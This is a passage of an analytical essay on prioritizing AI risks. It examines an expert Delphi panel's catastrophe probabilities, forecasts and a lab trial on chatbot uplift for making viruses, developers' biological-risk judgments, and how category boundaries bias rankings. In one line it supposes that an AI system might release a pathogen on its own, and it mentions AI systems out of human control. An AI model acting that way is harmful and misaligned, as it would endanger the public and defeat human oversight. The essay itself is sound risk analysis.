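Saeri and colleagues accept that broad categories may have hidden important differences, but say that finer ones would have meant too much work for raters. Each subdomain already required two sets of points and 28 ratings: the vulnerability and the responsibility of seven kinds of organization or person, and the vulnerability of 14 industries. Splitting 4.2 into hacking, autonomous weapons and CBRN would have added 56 ratings for anyone who rated all three. They propose a follow-up that looks inside the highest-priority categories. A simpler remedy would have been one extra question asking the 84 raters of 4.2 which part of the category accounted for most of their points on catastrophe.

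Even if biology had its own rating, a pandemic that killed two million people and one that killed most of humanity would both score 5, because the scale's top level has no ceiling.

### Who the raters were

The 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks chose that field themselves. To join the panel, they needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory or a think tank, or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk. Even a virologist who specialized in pandemics would not have qualified without having worked on AI. The published breakdown of the panel doesn't show how many of the 84 knew about biology and how many about computer security.

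The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so comparing two subdomains in the results table partly means comparing two groups of people. Environmental harm and weapons tied at 12%, for example, but 34 people rated the first and 84 rated the second. Saeri and colleagues wanted raters who knew enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the subjects they work on.

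Recruitment could also bias the ratings in the same direction. The team invited 826 people from its own database and through colleagues' nominations, and 163, or 20%, completed the survey. Other panelists came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than those who don't. About 79% of the panel were from North America or Europe. The team suggests reweighting the sample in future studies and repeating the survey as AI changes.

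The panel also overlapped with the people who write catalogs. Many panelists are among the study's 188 authors. Those authors include Jessica Newman, who worked on the Berkeley profile, and Ze Shen Chin, whose paper on catastrophic risks is one of the repository's sources.

Panelists disagreed sharply about the worst cases. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks, with 84 raters, implies a standard deviation of around 29 points in individual answers, which is larger than the 21% average. Since no answer could be below zero, many must have been close to zero and others far above 21%, so few panelists may have given an answer near the average. Two rounds of feedback did not resolve the disagreement. Saeri and colleagues say it was greater for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities, than for those with precedents, such as cybercrime. The weapons and cyberattacks category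 contains both kinds.

### Are the probabilities too high?

The panel gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Even with mitigations, all 24 were above 5%, including exposure to toxic content. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The team warns against this calculation because catastrophes would probably be related and the panel never estimated the chance of at least one occurring. Still, if an expert thinks an AI catastrophe by 2030 is much less likely than that, they have a reason to distrust the individual figures too, unless nearly all the catastrophes would happen together.

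Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities well below 1% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though their threshold was 800 million deaths instead of one million. The stricter definition must explain some of the difference. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. They say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but a factor of ten would turn 21% into about 2%. The question they cite from one platform, Metaculus, also has a different threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

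The relative figures may be more reliable than the absolute ones. If everyone on the panel was too pessimistic to about the same degree, weapons and cyberattacks would still rank above false information for the chance of catastrophe. But the pessimism may have varied by subject. The team notes that people may find it easier to picture an attack crossing a threshold than a gradual social change doing so, which would raise the ratings for weapons relative to subjects like inequality.

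It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts attributed to AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. He suggested that if they barely changed, AI might not have increased the risks at all, and people might simply be associating it with everything it touches. A panelist rating unequal performance across groups similarly asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI.

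The doubt matters for biology because uplift compares what an attacker can do with AI to what he could do without it. Subdomain 4.2 covers "using AI systems to develop" weapons, which would include a terrorist who asked a chatbot for something he could have found in a library book. If his attack killed more than a million people, it would be a catastrophe on the panel's scale even though AI had made no difference.

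## Does the possible size of the harm justify putting biology first?

How biological misuse ranks among AI misuses by expected deaths depends on how much AI raises the chance of an engineered pandemic. Such a pandemic could kill far more people than fraud or disinformation is likely to, but only the risk that AI adds should count. If AI adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a pandemic each year, biology probably belongs near the top of the list, but if AI adds nothing, biology belongs at the bottom even though a pandemic would be just as deadly.

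### The argument from rare disasters

Criminals and terrorists have so far killed very few people with biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite a review that found 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. Together these killed six people, five of them in the American anthrax letter attacks of 2001. States have killed many more people with biological weapons, including an estimated 30,000 in an outbreak set off by one Japanese attack in China.

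Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that this record understates the danger, because death tolls from terrorism follow a power law. In a power law small events are common and large ones rare, but the large ones can still account for most of the deaths. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons they use roughly this rule:

chance that an attack kills more than x people ≈ x^(−0.5)

If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack only about three times rarer, about 1 attack in 32 kills more than 1,000 people, and 1 in 1,000 kills more than a million. Assuming one attack a year, the chance of an attack that kills more than a million people is 0.1% a year. Each tenfold step up in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step below it. If the worst possible attack killed 5 billion people, about 99% of the expected deaths would come from attacks that killed more than a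 million.

That result is fragile because the formula assumes that every attack kills someone, while the figure of one attack a year includes hoaxes and incidents that hurt nobody. Only two of the recorded incidents seem to have been deadly, or about one every 20 years. At that rate, the chance of a million deaths falls from 0.1% to about 0.005% a year. The formula is also based mostly on small attacks and may not hold for attacks thousands of times larger. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their numbers initial guesses.

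They were mainly interested in extinction, and much of their argument depends on counting people who don't exist yet. They assume humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, so extinction would mean losing 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction then looks like good value. When they discount future benefits at 5% a year, the power-law model gives a cost of $190,000 to $500,000 for each year of life saved, while rich countries usually consider anything under $100,000 reasonable for healthcare. At that discount rate, preventing the worst attacks was still more cost-effective than preventing small ones, but no longer more cost-effective than ordinary medicine.

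The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known version of the argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that the most severe biological disasters are disproportionately harmful because they could endanger civilization.

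### What forecasters expect

None of those estimates was about chatbots. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked about them directly in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting contests. The researchers asked both groups how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

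| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures by AI companies to stop people from getting around a model's refusals, and a law requiring sellers of made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders. The AI measures also included keeping the most capable models' weights private, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Companies and governments have adopted these safeguards only in part. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* from November 2026 included a *Science* headline reporting new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA. But models that people can download and run privately are harder to restrict, according to Lianhe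 Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* (2026), which summarizes a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC.

Most of the experts thought AI would match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute ran the test with SecureBio, an American biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's model o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Someone who takes the forecasts literally should therefore have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% that spring. But the experts gave the higher number when they thought AI was years away from matching the virologists, and some of them might have concluded from the early result that the test was easier than it looked.

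An older set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported in 2023. Its 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) gives the following medians for engineered pathogens by 2100.

| Outcome | Biorisk specialists | Superforecasters |
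|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% |
| Kills at least 10% within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | 0.01% |

The gap between the two groups widens with the size of the disaster, from less than threefold in the top row to a hundredfold in the bottom one. They disagreed much more about extinction from biology than about extinction from all causes. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction from all causes at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The argument from rare disasters depends on the bottom of the table, where the two groups disagree most.

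It is hard to know which group to trust. Fourteen biorisk specialists started, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey. The Institute recruited partly among people who study existential risk, who may be more worried than other biologists. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, and these forecasts cover 78 years.

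The median specialist expected no biological weapon attack with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, which also seems hard to reconcile with the specialists' overall fears. Williams suggests that they may not have connected those fears to any particular route, or that they were thinking of one the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. The superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks of that size by states and 0.038 by everyone else. So states, which have the least need of a chatbot's help, accounted for about four-fifths of the large attacks they expected.

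### Three ways to rank four harms

Biological misuse ranks last by number of recorded incidents. Fraud and disinformation are common in the reported cases that Marchal and colleagues collected, but their categories don't include weapons. Criminals also already use AI for hacking. The biological cases are few and ambiguous. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article from October 2026, describes an alleged plot in India in which the suspects used chatbots to look up a toxin. It isn't clear that the answers helped them.

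Ranking harms by expected deaths can produce almost any order. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the forecast baseline chance of 0.3% a year gives 300 expected deaths a year, and a chance of 1.25% gives 1,250. AI accounts for the difference of 950 deaths a year.

But 100,000 was the minimum, and a real epidemic could be much worse. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI paper, models attackers who work alone. In one scenario, AI raises the yearly chance that one of them starts an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper estimates would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the extra 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

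Suppose also that AI-made disinformation kills 1,000 people a year, for example by persuading patients to refuse treatment, that AI-assisted cyberattacks kill 300 by shutting down hospitals, and that fraud kills 50 through suicide. These three figures are invented. The table shows the expected deaths from biological misuse and its rank among the four harms.

| Chance of an epidemic that AI adds each year | If it kills 100,000 | If it kills 1.4 million |
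|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 (fourth) | 0 (fourth) |
| 0.1 points (help for non-experts, with safeguards) | 100 (third) | 1,400 (first) |
| 0.95 points (help for non-experts, no safeguards) | 950 (second) | 13,300 (first) |

Whether biological misuse ranks at the bottom or the top depends on whether AI is assumed to make an epidemic more likely at all. If an epidemic kills 1.4 million people on average, raising its yearly chance by 1 in 1,400 would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, equal to the figure for disinformation. The average toll matters only if the extra chance is above zero.

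Ranking harms by deaths puts biological misuse above fraud, which mostly takes people's money. GovAI's figure of 12,000 deaths is equivalent to about $100 billion in damage, so if AI-assisted fraud cost its victims more than that each year, a ranking by money would put fraud first. Disinformation can also swing an election, a harm that a count of deaths would miss.

Biological misuse is probably the harm most likely to kill more than a million people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the superforecasters' answers into yearly rates and gets 0.04% to 0.06% for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. The experts' baseline for an epidemic of more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. The chance of more than a million deaths should be somewhere between those numbers, though they come from different groups of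 people, and most of that risk may have nothing to do with AI. Cyberattacks and disinformation could also kill that many, but more would have to go wrong. A cyberattack would probably have to cut off power or water to a large region for weeks, and disinformation would have to help start a war or wreck the response to a natural pandemic. The Delphi panel's 21% can't settle the order because it is a single figure for both weapons and cyberattacks.

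### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test of whether AI helps beginners. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to complete tasks that together approximate making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading chatbots of the time, with safety filters off.

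Of the 77 people with chatbots, 4 (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with chatbots cutting a novice's chances of finishing by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. If one more person in the chatbot group had finished, the rates would have been almost identical. With only nine successes in total, this null result can rule out a tenfold effect but not a doubling.

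Other results point to modest help. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each one. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. As the weeks passed, participants with chatbots lowered their estimates of how much the chatbots had helped, while those without raised their estimates of how much chatbots would have helped.

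The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. Their median forecast was a success rate of 12% without chatbots and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, which suggests that people who regularly do laboratory work forget how hard it is for beginners.

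Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028. Their estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. If a future trial found a fivefold uplift, they would put the risk at 0.7%, up from 0.3% originally. The extra 0.4 points would still put biological misuse first in the right-hand column of the table above and second in the other. So a large effect in the laboratory needn't raise the risk by as much, but even a fairly small increase in risk is enough to change the ranking.

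Their forecasts have two weaknesses as a measure of AI misuse. "Human-caused" included accidental laboratory leaks, which are not misuse. The forecasts also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1% before the forecasters saw the results, a 200-fold difference. At 1.4 million deaths per outbreak, that is 70 to 14,000 expected deaths a year. The average would probably be higher than the median, because a few very high forecasts can raise an average much more than a few very low ones can reduce it.

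The trial also tested models that are now old. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the chatbots often gave wrong advice. In their view, this explains part of the null result, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but only running one would settle the question, since better advice helps only people who can carry it out. The forecasters didn't expect a big jump. After seeing the 2025 results, their median prediction for the chatbot group was 7% success in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

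### What developers report about current models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on testing and safeguards, with each major model. The company's "CB-1" level is for models that could help with known chemical or biological weapons, and "CB-2" is for models that could help with novel weapons of these kinds.

In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. In September Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable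 5.1, the general version, has stricter safeguards on biology.

A company can treat a model as having a dangerous capability when it cannot rule the capability out, as several did in 2025. The CB-1 label is therefore better evidence that a company is being cautious than that its model provides uplift. Outsiders also have trouble checking these judgments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examined the public evidence behind Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, and notes that the finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations.

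Few developers had tested uplift on people when Hong and colleagues began their trial. By July 2025, only Anthropic, out of seven companies, had reported such a trial, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic's trial gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan and required no laboratory work.

The findings of Hong and colleagues don't contradict Anthropic's strongest warning, because their study covered beginners and the warning is about attackers with money and expertise. The cases of suspected misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved people with training. According to Lianhe Zaobao, all five cases concerned researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic closed their accounts. Scientists do similar work for legitimate reasons, such as preparing for natural pandemics, so these researchers may not have been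 trying to make a weapon. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London quoted by Digi24, thinks that in cases like these AI amplifies existing expertise.

If she is right, AI changes the risk differently than Hendrycks and colleagues emphasized. They expected it to increase the number of people who could cause a pandemic. Helping existing experts would hardly change that number, but it could make the worst attack deadlier, which would raise the average death toll but not the chance of an epidemic.

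### The sceptics and the reply to them

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Peppin and colleagues, examined two threat models, or accounts of who would do the harm and how AI would help. In one, a chatbot gives an attacker information and helps with planning. In the other, specialized biological AI tools help create something new. They found the research on both immature, often speculative, and frequently unclear about its methods, and concluded that the evidence didn't support the popular fears. Their verdict on chatbots is out of date because it predates the models of 2025 and 2026. Their call for better experiments still holds up well, and the best experiment since then gave them some support.

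Sceptics' main reason for doubt is the physical work an attack requires. Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian security researcher quoted by Lianhe Zaobao, says that having a recipe is different from being able to carry it out. Even with free materials and eight weeks to practice, about 94% of the novices in the trial failed. An attacker would also have to pay for equipment, avoid attention and release what he made. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that an attacker would bother, since biological weapons are costly, hard to aim and have no record of success, and there are easier ways to kill people.

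Scientists at SecureBio dispute the first part of this. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, and that a lack of experience is a poor basis for security. That is a fair warning to governments, but a barrier too weak to rely on can still stop most of the people who face it. The number of attackers also matters, since a 5% success rate is much less reassuring with a hundred attackers than with two.

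The other reason for doubt is that nothing like this has happened. According to Williams, no biological weapon is even suspected of having killed 100,000 people. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, but argues that this shouldn't end the inquiry.

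As with catalogs built from incidents, the lack of past attacks is weak evidence about how likely rare events are. If the chance of a large attack were 0.3% a year, there would be a 79% chance of seeing none in 80 years. Capable chatbots have existed for only a few years, and even at 1.5% a year, the chance of three years without a large attack is about 96%. The period since they appeared therefore provides little evidence for choosing between the experts' low estimate and their high one.

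Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that uncertainty about a very small risk should usually make people more worried. Suppose you are 90% sure that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in a million, and think there is a 10% chance that your model is wrong and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. Your overall estimate should be

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure you were 90% sure of. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that you are wrong.

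These replies defeat the claim that biological misuse can't be a serious risk because it has never killed many people. But they don't show that it is one, and someone could use the same arithmetic to defend any imaginary disaster. The case for biology has better support than most, though the part that concerns AI remains speculative. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions, states have run weapons programs for decades, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

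### Biology against the other catastrophes

The possible size of the harm is a decent reason to put biological misuse above fraud in a list of all harms, but a much weaker one in a list where every harm is enormous. In the 2022 tournament, every group of participants considered biology the least likely of the three man-made dangers covered (AI, nuclear weapons and biology) to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

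That comparison is dated, because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its categories also overlap, since a pandemic engineered with AI could count under both AI and biology. Even so, anyone who puts engineered pandemics first in an overview of catastrophe to rank them by expected deaths would need evidence that biology has since overtaken nuclear war and AI systems out of human control. The forecasts by Williams and colleagues don't provide that evidence, because they covered only biology.

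The experts' estimates do support a different reason for putting biology first. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus, the experts thought safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths. If measures people already know how to take can reduce a danger that much, it can deserve to come first even when another danger is larger.

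## Do list order and category boundaries change what readers think is important?

Category boundaries probably affect what readers think is important. In experiments going back to 1978, people gave a cause more weight when researchers split it into several entries, and they hardly noticed when researchers took other causes off the list. Professionals made the same mistakes as students. But the experiments were about cars, deaths and company accounts, not AI. They tested how a list was divided rather than its order, for which there is much less evidence.

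### Taking branches off a tree

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the possible reasons a car won't start. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to think through how something can fail. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw the full tree, while others saw one with three branches missing. They estimated how many failures in every hundred belonged to each branch.

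People shown the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group's tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". That branch should have received about 47%, but it received 14%. Most of the rest went to the branches people could still see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although the group had no new information about batteries. Experienced mechanics did better than students, but they still increased the share for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

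A catastrophe-focused overview resembles the tree with missing branches. Someone who has just read about four ways AI could kill millions may overestimate their share of all the harm AI does. The comparison isn't perfect, because readers can usually tell from the title that smaller harms are missing.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, while adding detail under a branch made little difference. If the same holds for AI, giving biological weapons their own heading in the MIT repository would make them seem more important than a longer description within subdomain 4.2 would.

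Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people don't correct for causes missing from a fault tree: the missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure what belongs in which branch, or they trust that whoever drew the tree included the main causes. It seems reasonable to trust a government risk list, and that trust would make its omissions harder to notice. Knowing the subject helps, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that even the better-informed participants did not fully correct for what was missing.

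### Unpacking an event, and starting from equal shares

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained such results by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In one of their studies, people gave an average probability of 58% that a death was from natural causes. Other people judged the components separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

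One objection is that participants may have taken the longer list as a hint from the researchers. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own phone number. The researchers hadn't chosen the digit, so it couldn't be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

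Unpacking the alternatives to an event, by listing them in more detail, lowers the event's judged probability. A catalog that breaks discrimination into a dozen types could therefore make a biological attack seem less likely, even if its entry on weapons stayed the same.

The effect can be large among people who make such judgments professionally. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) gave experienced staff of large international accounting firms information about a client, and splitting one hypothesis into four equivalent ones more than doubled how likely they thought it was. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found cases where the judged probabilities of the parts added up to less than that of the whole.

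Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people begin by giving every category on the list an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. This is partition dependence, and it can be written as a weighted average:

judged share = (1 − w) × what the person believes + w × (1 ÷ number of categories)

Here w is the strength of the pull toward equal shares. The wording of a question can also set how many categories people consider. If asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people may think of two cases, it will or it won't, and start from a probability of 1/2. If asked which day will be hottest, they may think of seven and start from a probability of 1/7 for Sunday.

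In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people's probability estimates were biased toward giving each listed category an equal share, both when they judged separate events and when they judged ranges of a quantity. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking others for probabilities, also showed it.

### Weapons and hacking in a list of 24

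If a reader divided attention evenly over the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, weapons and cyberattacks, which share subdomain 4.2, would get 1/24 of it, or about 4%. If that subdomain were split into hacking, autonomous weapons, biological weapons, chemical weapons, and nuclear and radiological weapons, the list would have 28 entries, and the same topics would get 5/28, or about 18%.

The table shows biology's share in that list and in some shorter ones, assuming a reader also divides each shared heading evenly among its contents.

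| List | Headings | Share of the heading with biology | Biology's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository as published | 24 | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| MIT repository with 4.2 split into five | 28 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Four catastrophic risks, one of them CBRN | 4 | 25% | 6.3% |
| Three catastrophic risks, one of them biological and chemical | 3 | 33% | 17% |
| Three catastrophic risks, one of them biological | 3 | 33% | 33% |

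Biology's share is 40 times as large in the last row as in the first. The third row has as many categories as Google DeepMind's framework, and the fourth has as many as OpenAI's.

This is only an illustration. Few readers divide their attention evenly, and anyone who has heard of smallpox starts with some idea of how bad a biological attack would be. Take a reader who thinks weapons and hacking deserve 10% of the attention, and suppose w is 0.3. With 24 subdomains, the formula gives 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 4.2%, or about 8%. Splitting the subdomain into five raises this to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 17.9%, or about 12%. For a better-informed reader, with w at 0.1, the share rises only from 9.4% to 10.8%.

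No published experiment appears to have shown readers the same AI risks in different orders or under different headings and compared their judgments. Surveys come closest. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters judge the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, from bias to terrorists with AI weapons, but it did not test the effect of the list itself. The best evidence on order in this field is an anecdote about a law firm that presented part of NIST's alphabetical list as the most significant risks.

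A fairly simple experiment could test whether order and category boundaries affect readers' priorities. Researchers could write four versions of one list, placing biological weapons first or last and under their own heading or a shared one. They could give each version to a different group of compliance officers and ask them to divide a fixed budget among the listed risks. Because the versions would otherwise be identical, differences between the groups' budgets would come from the order and the headings.

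### The same effect in the experts' ratings

Partition dependence may also have affected the Delphi panel's ratings. Saeri and colleagues used five levels of harm, so equal shares would put 20% on catastrophe. If the weight on equal shares, w, were 0.25, an expert who considered a catastrophe from some risk impossible would still give it 0.25 × 20%, or 5%. Every subdomain's average was above 5%, even with mitigations. This is consistent with partition dependence, though experts could have given those answers for other reasons.

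The pull wouldn't explain the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, which is already slightly above an equal share. It would make the gap between that category and the others look too small. With w at 0.25 again, the beliefs behind the published figures would be

weapons and cyberattacks: (21.0% − 5%) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 21.3%

false information: (12.8% − 5%) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 10.4%

Weapons and cyberattacks would then be about twice as likely as false information to cause a catastrophe, rather than 1.6 times as likely. The value of w is a guess, and it may have differed between the raters of the two subdomains.

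Category boundaries matter in a different way for the question about experts' top three concerns. The loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer agree on basic facts, was chosen by 21.6% of experts, just behind disinformation. Another team might have combined these two similar subjects. The combined category would have taken first place from weapons and cyberattacks unless more than three-quarters of the people who chose the loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. Combining weapons with dangerous capabilities, which also had 21.6%, could then return weapons to first place.

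Splitting subdomain 4.2 would have reduced biology's support in that vote. About 73 experts picked 4.2. If each had instead picked one of five parts, and their votes had divided evenly, each part would have received about 15 votes, or 5% of the panel. Each part would have looked like a minor concern, although the same people were just as worried. So a finer list gives weapons more weight when readers spread their attention across it, but it can give each weapon less when they vote for only a few entries.

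### What a category needs before anyone ranks it

In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (2000), Morgan, Florig and colleagues argue that hazards must be grouped because nobody can rank thousands of them individually, and that choosing the groups involves value judgments that can change the ranking. They expect most agencies to start by grouping hazards by what enters the environment or by the event that starts the harm, and then to adjust. They advise considering several schemes and borrowing from each. Ideally, different groups of people would carry out separate rankings with different categories, but Morgan and colleagues doubt that agencies have the money or patience. Konisky compared American projects that ranked environmental risks and found that differences in their design had "a profound impact on risk ranking results".

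Subdomain 4.2 groups risks by the event that starts them, a deliberate attack. This is a sensible starting point, but the category has problems when used for ranking.

Categories used for a ranking shouldn't overlap, or the same risk gets counted twice. Category 4.2 overlaps with the dangerous capabilities category. Slattery and colleagues filed each database entry under only one category, but people who later rate the two categories may still have the same pandemic in mind for both.

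One score should also describe everything in the category. No single score fits all of 4.2, because stolen credit card numbers and a released virus have almost nothing in common apart from an attacker. A single score fits CBRN better, since everything in it is a weapon that can kill, though the category still mixes nerve agents with contagious viruses.

A ranking is more useful if an organization can act on each category. Responses to the risks in category 4.2 range from fixing software to screening orders for synthetic DNA. For CBRN, one team could at least test a model for dangerous knowledge and have it refuse dangerous requests. But the Johns Hopkins researchers considered even CBRN too broad and wanted separate precautions for each kind of weapon.

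The categories should also be about equally broad. The repository gives fraud its own subdomain, while hacking, drones and every weapon of mass destruction share one. They share it because the team widened an entry about computer code when it needed a place for weapons. NIST's list is more even, since CBRN is one of only 12 risks, but it separates hateful content from obscene content, which is a finer distinction than any it makes among weapons.

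CBRN is therefore the better of the two for ranking, but neither shows how a panel rates biology on its own. A separate biological category would be better still, though it would mix agents that spread between people with agents like anthrax that rarely do. A further split could separate the agents that might start a pandemic, as the Johns Hopkins researchers nearly did when they proposed a threshold of harm to society. Each split makes the scores easier to interpret, but it adds work for the raters and raises the total share that weapons get from anyone who tends to weight categories equally.

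One way to avoid this is to have raters divide points in two steps, first among a few broad groups and then within each group. Splitting weapons into five categories would then not change the broad group's total. The choice of broad groups would still affect the ratings, so it would be worth trying more than one set.

### Does leading with catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics of existential-risk messaging argue that talk of catastrophe does more than distort how people weigh one category against another; it also takes attention and money that present harms need. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. It also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics accused people worried about existential risk of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe and ignoring the others. If that second criticism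 is right, a document that leads with engineered pandemics could distract readers from nuclear war as well as from biased software.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from harm happening now. According to this argument, it does so because it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

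They found little support for most of it. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have increased both the investment and the worry. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. They concede there could be some trade-offs, for example if money spent removing bias and toxic language from training data did nothing about existential risk.

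One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so this isn't a neutral verdict. The legislative evidence shows that politicians kept passing laws about present harms, but not how many they would have passed if nobody had been talking about extinction.

Critics could point to the *International AI Safety Report*, which dropped bias, privacy and copyright in 2026. Space in a report is limited, so giving priority to some harms leaves less room for others. Whether the omission hurts the public depends on whether people read about those harms elsewhere.

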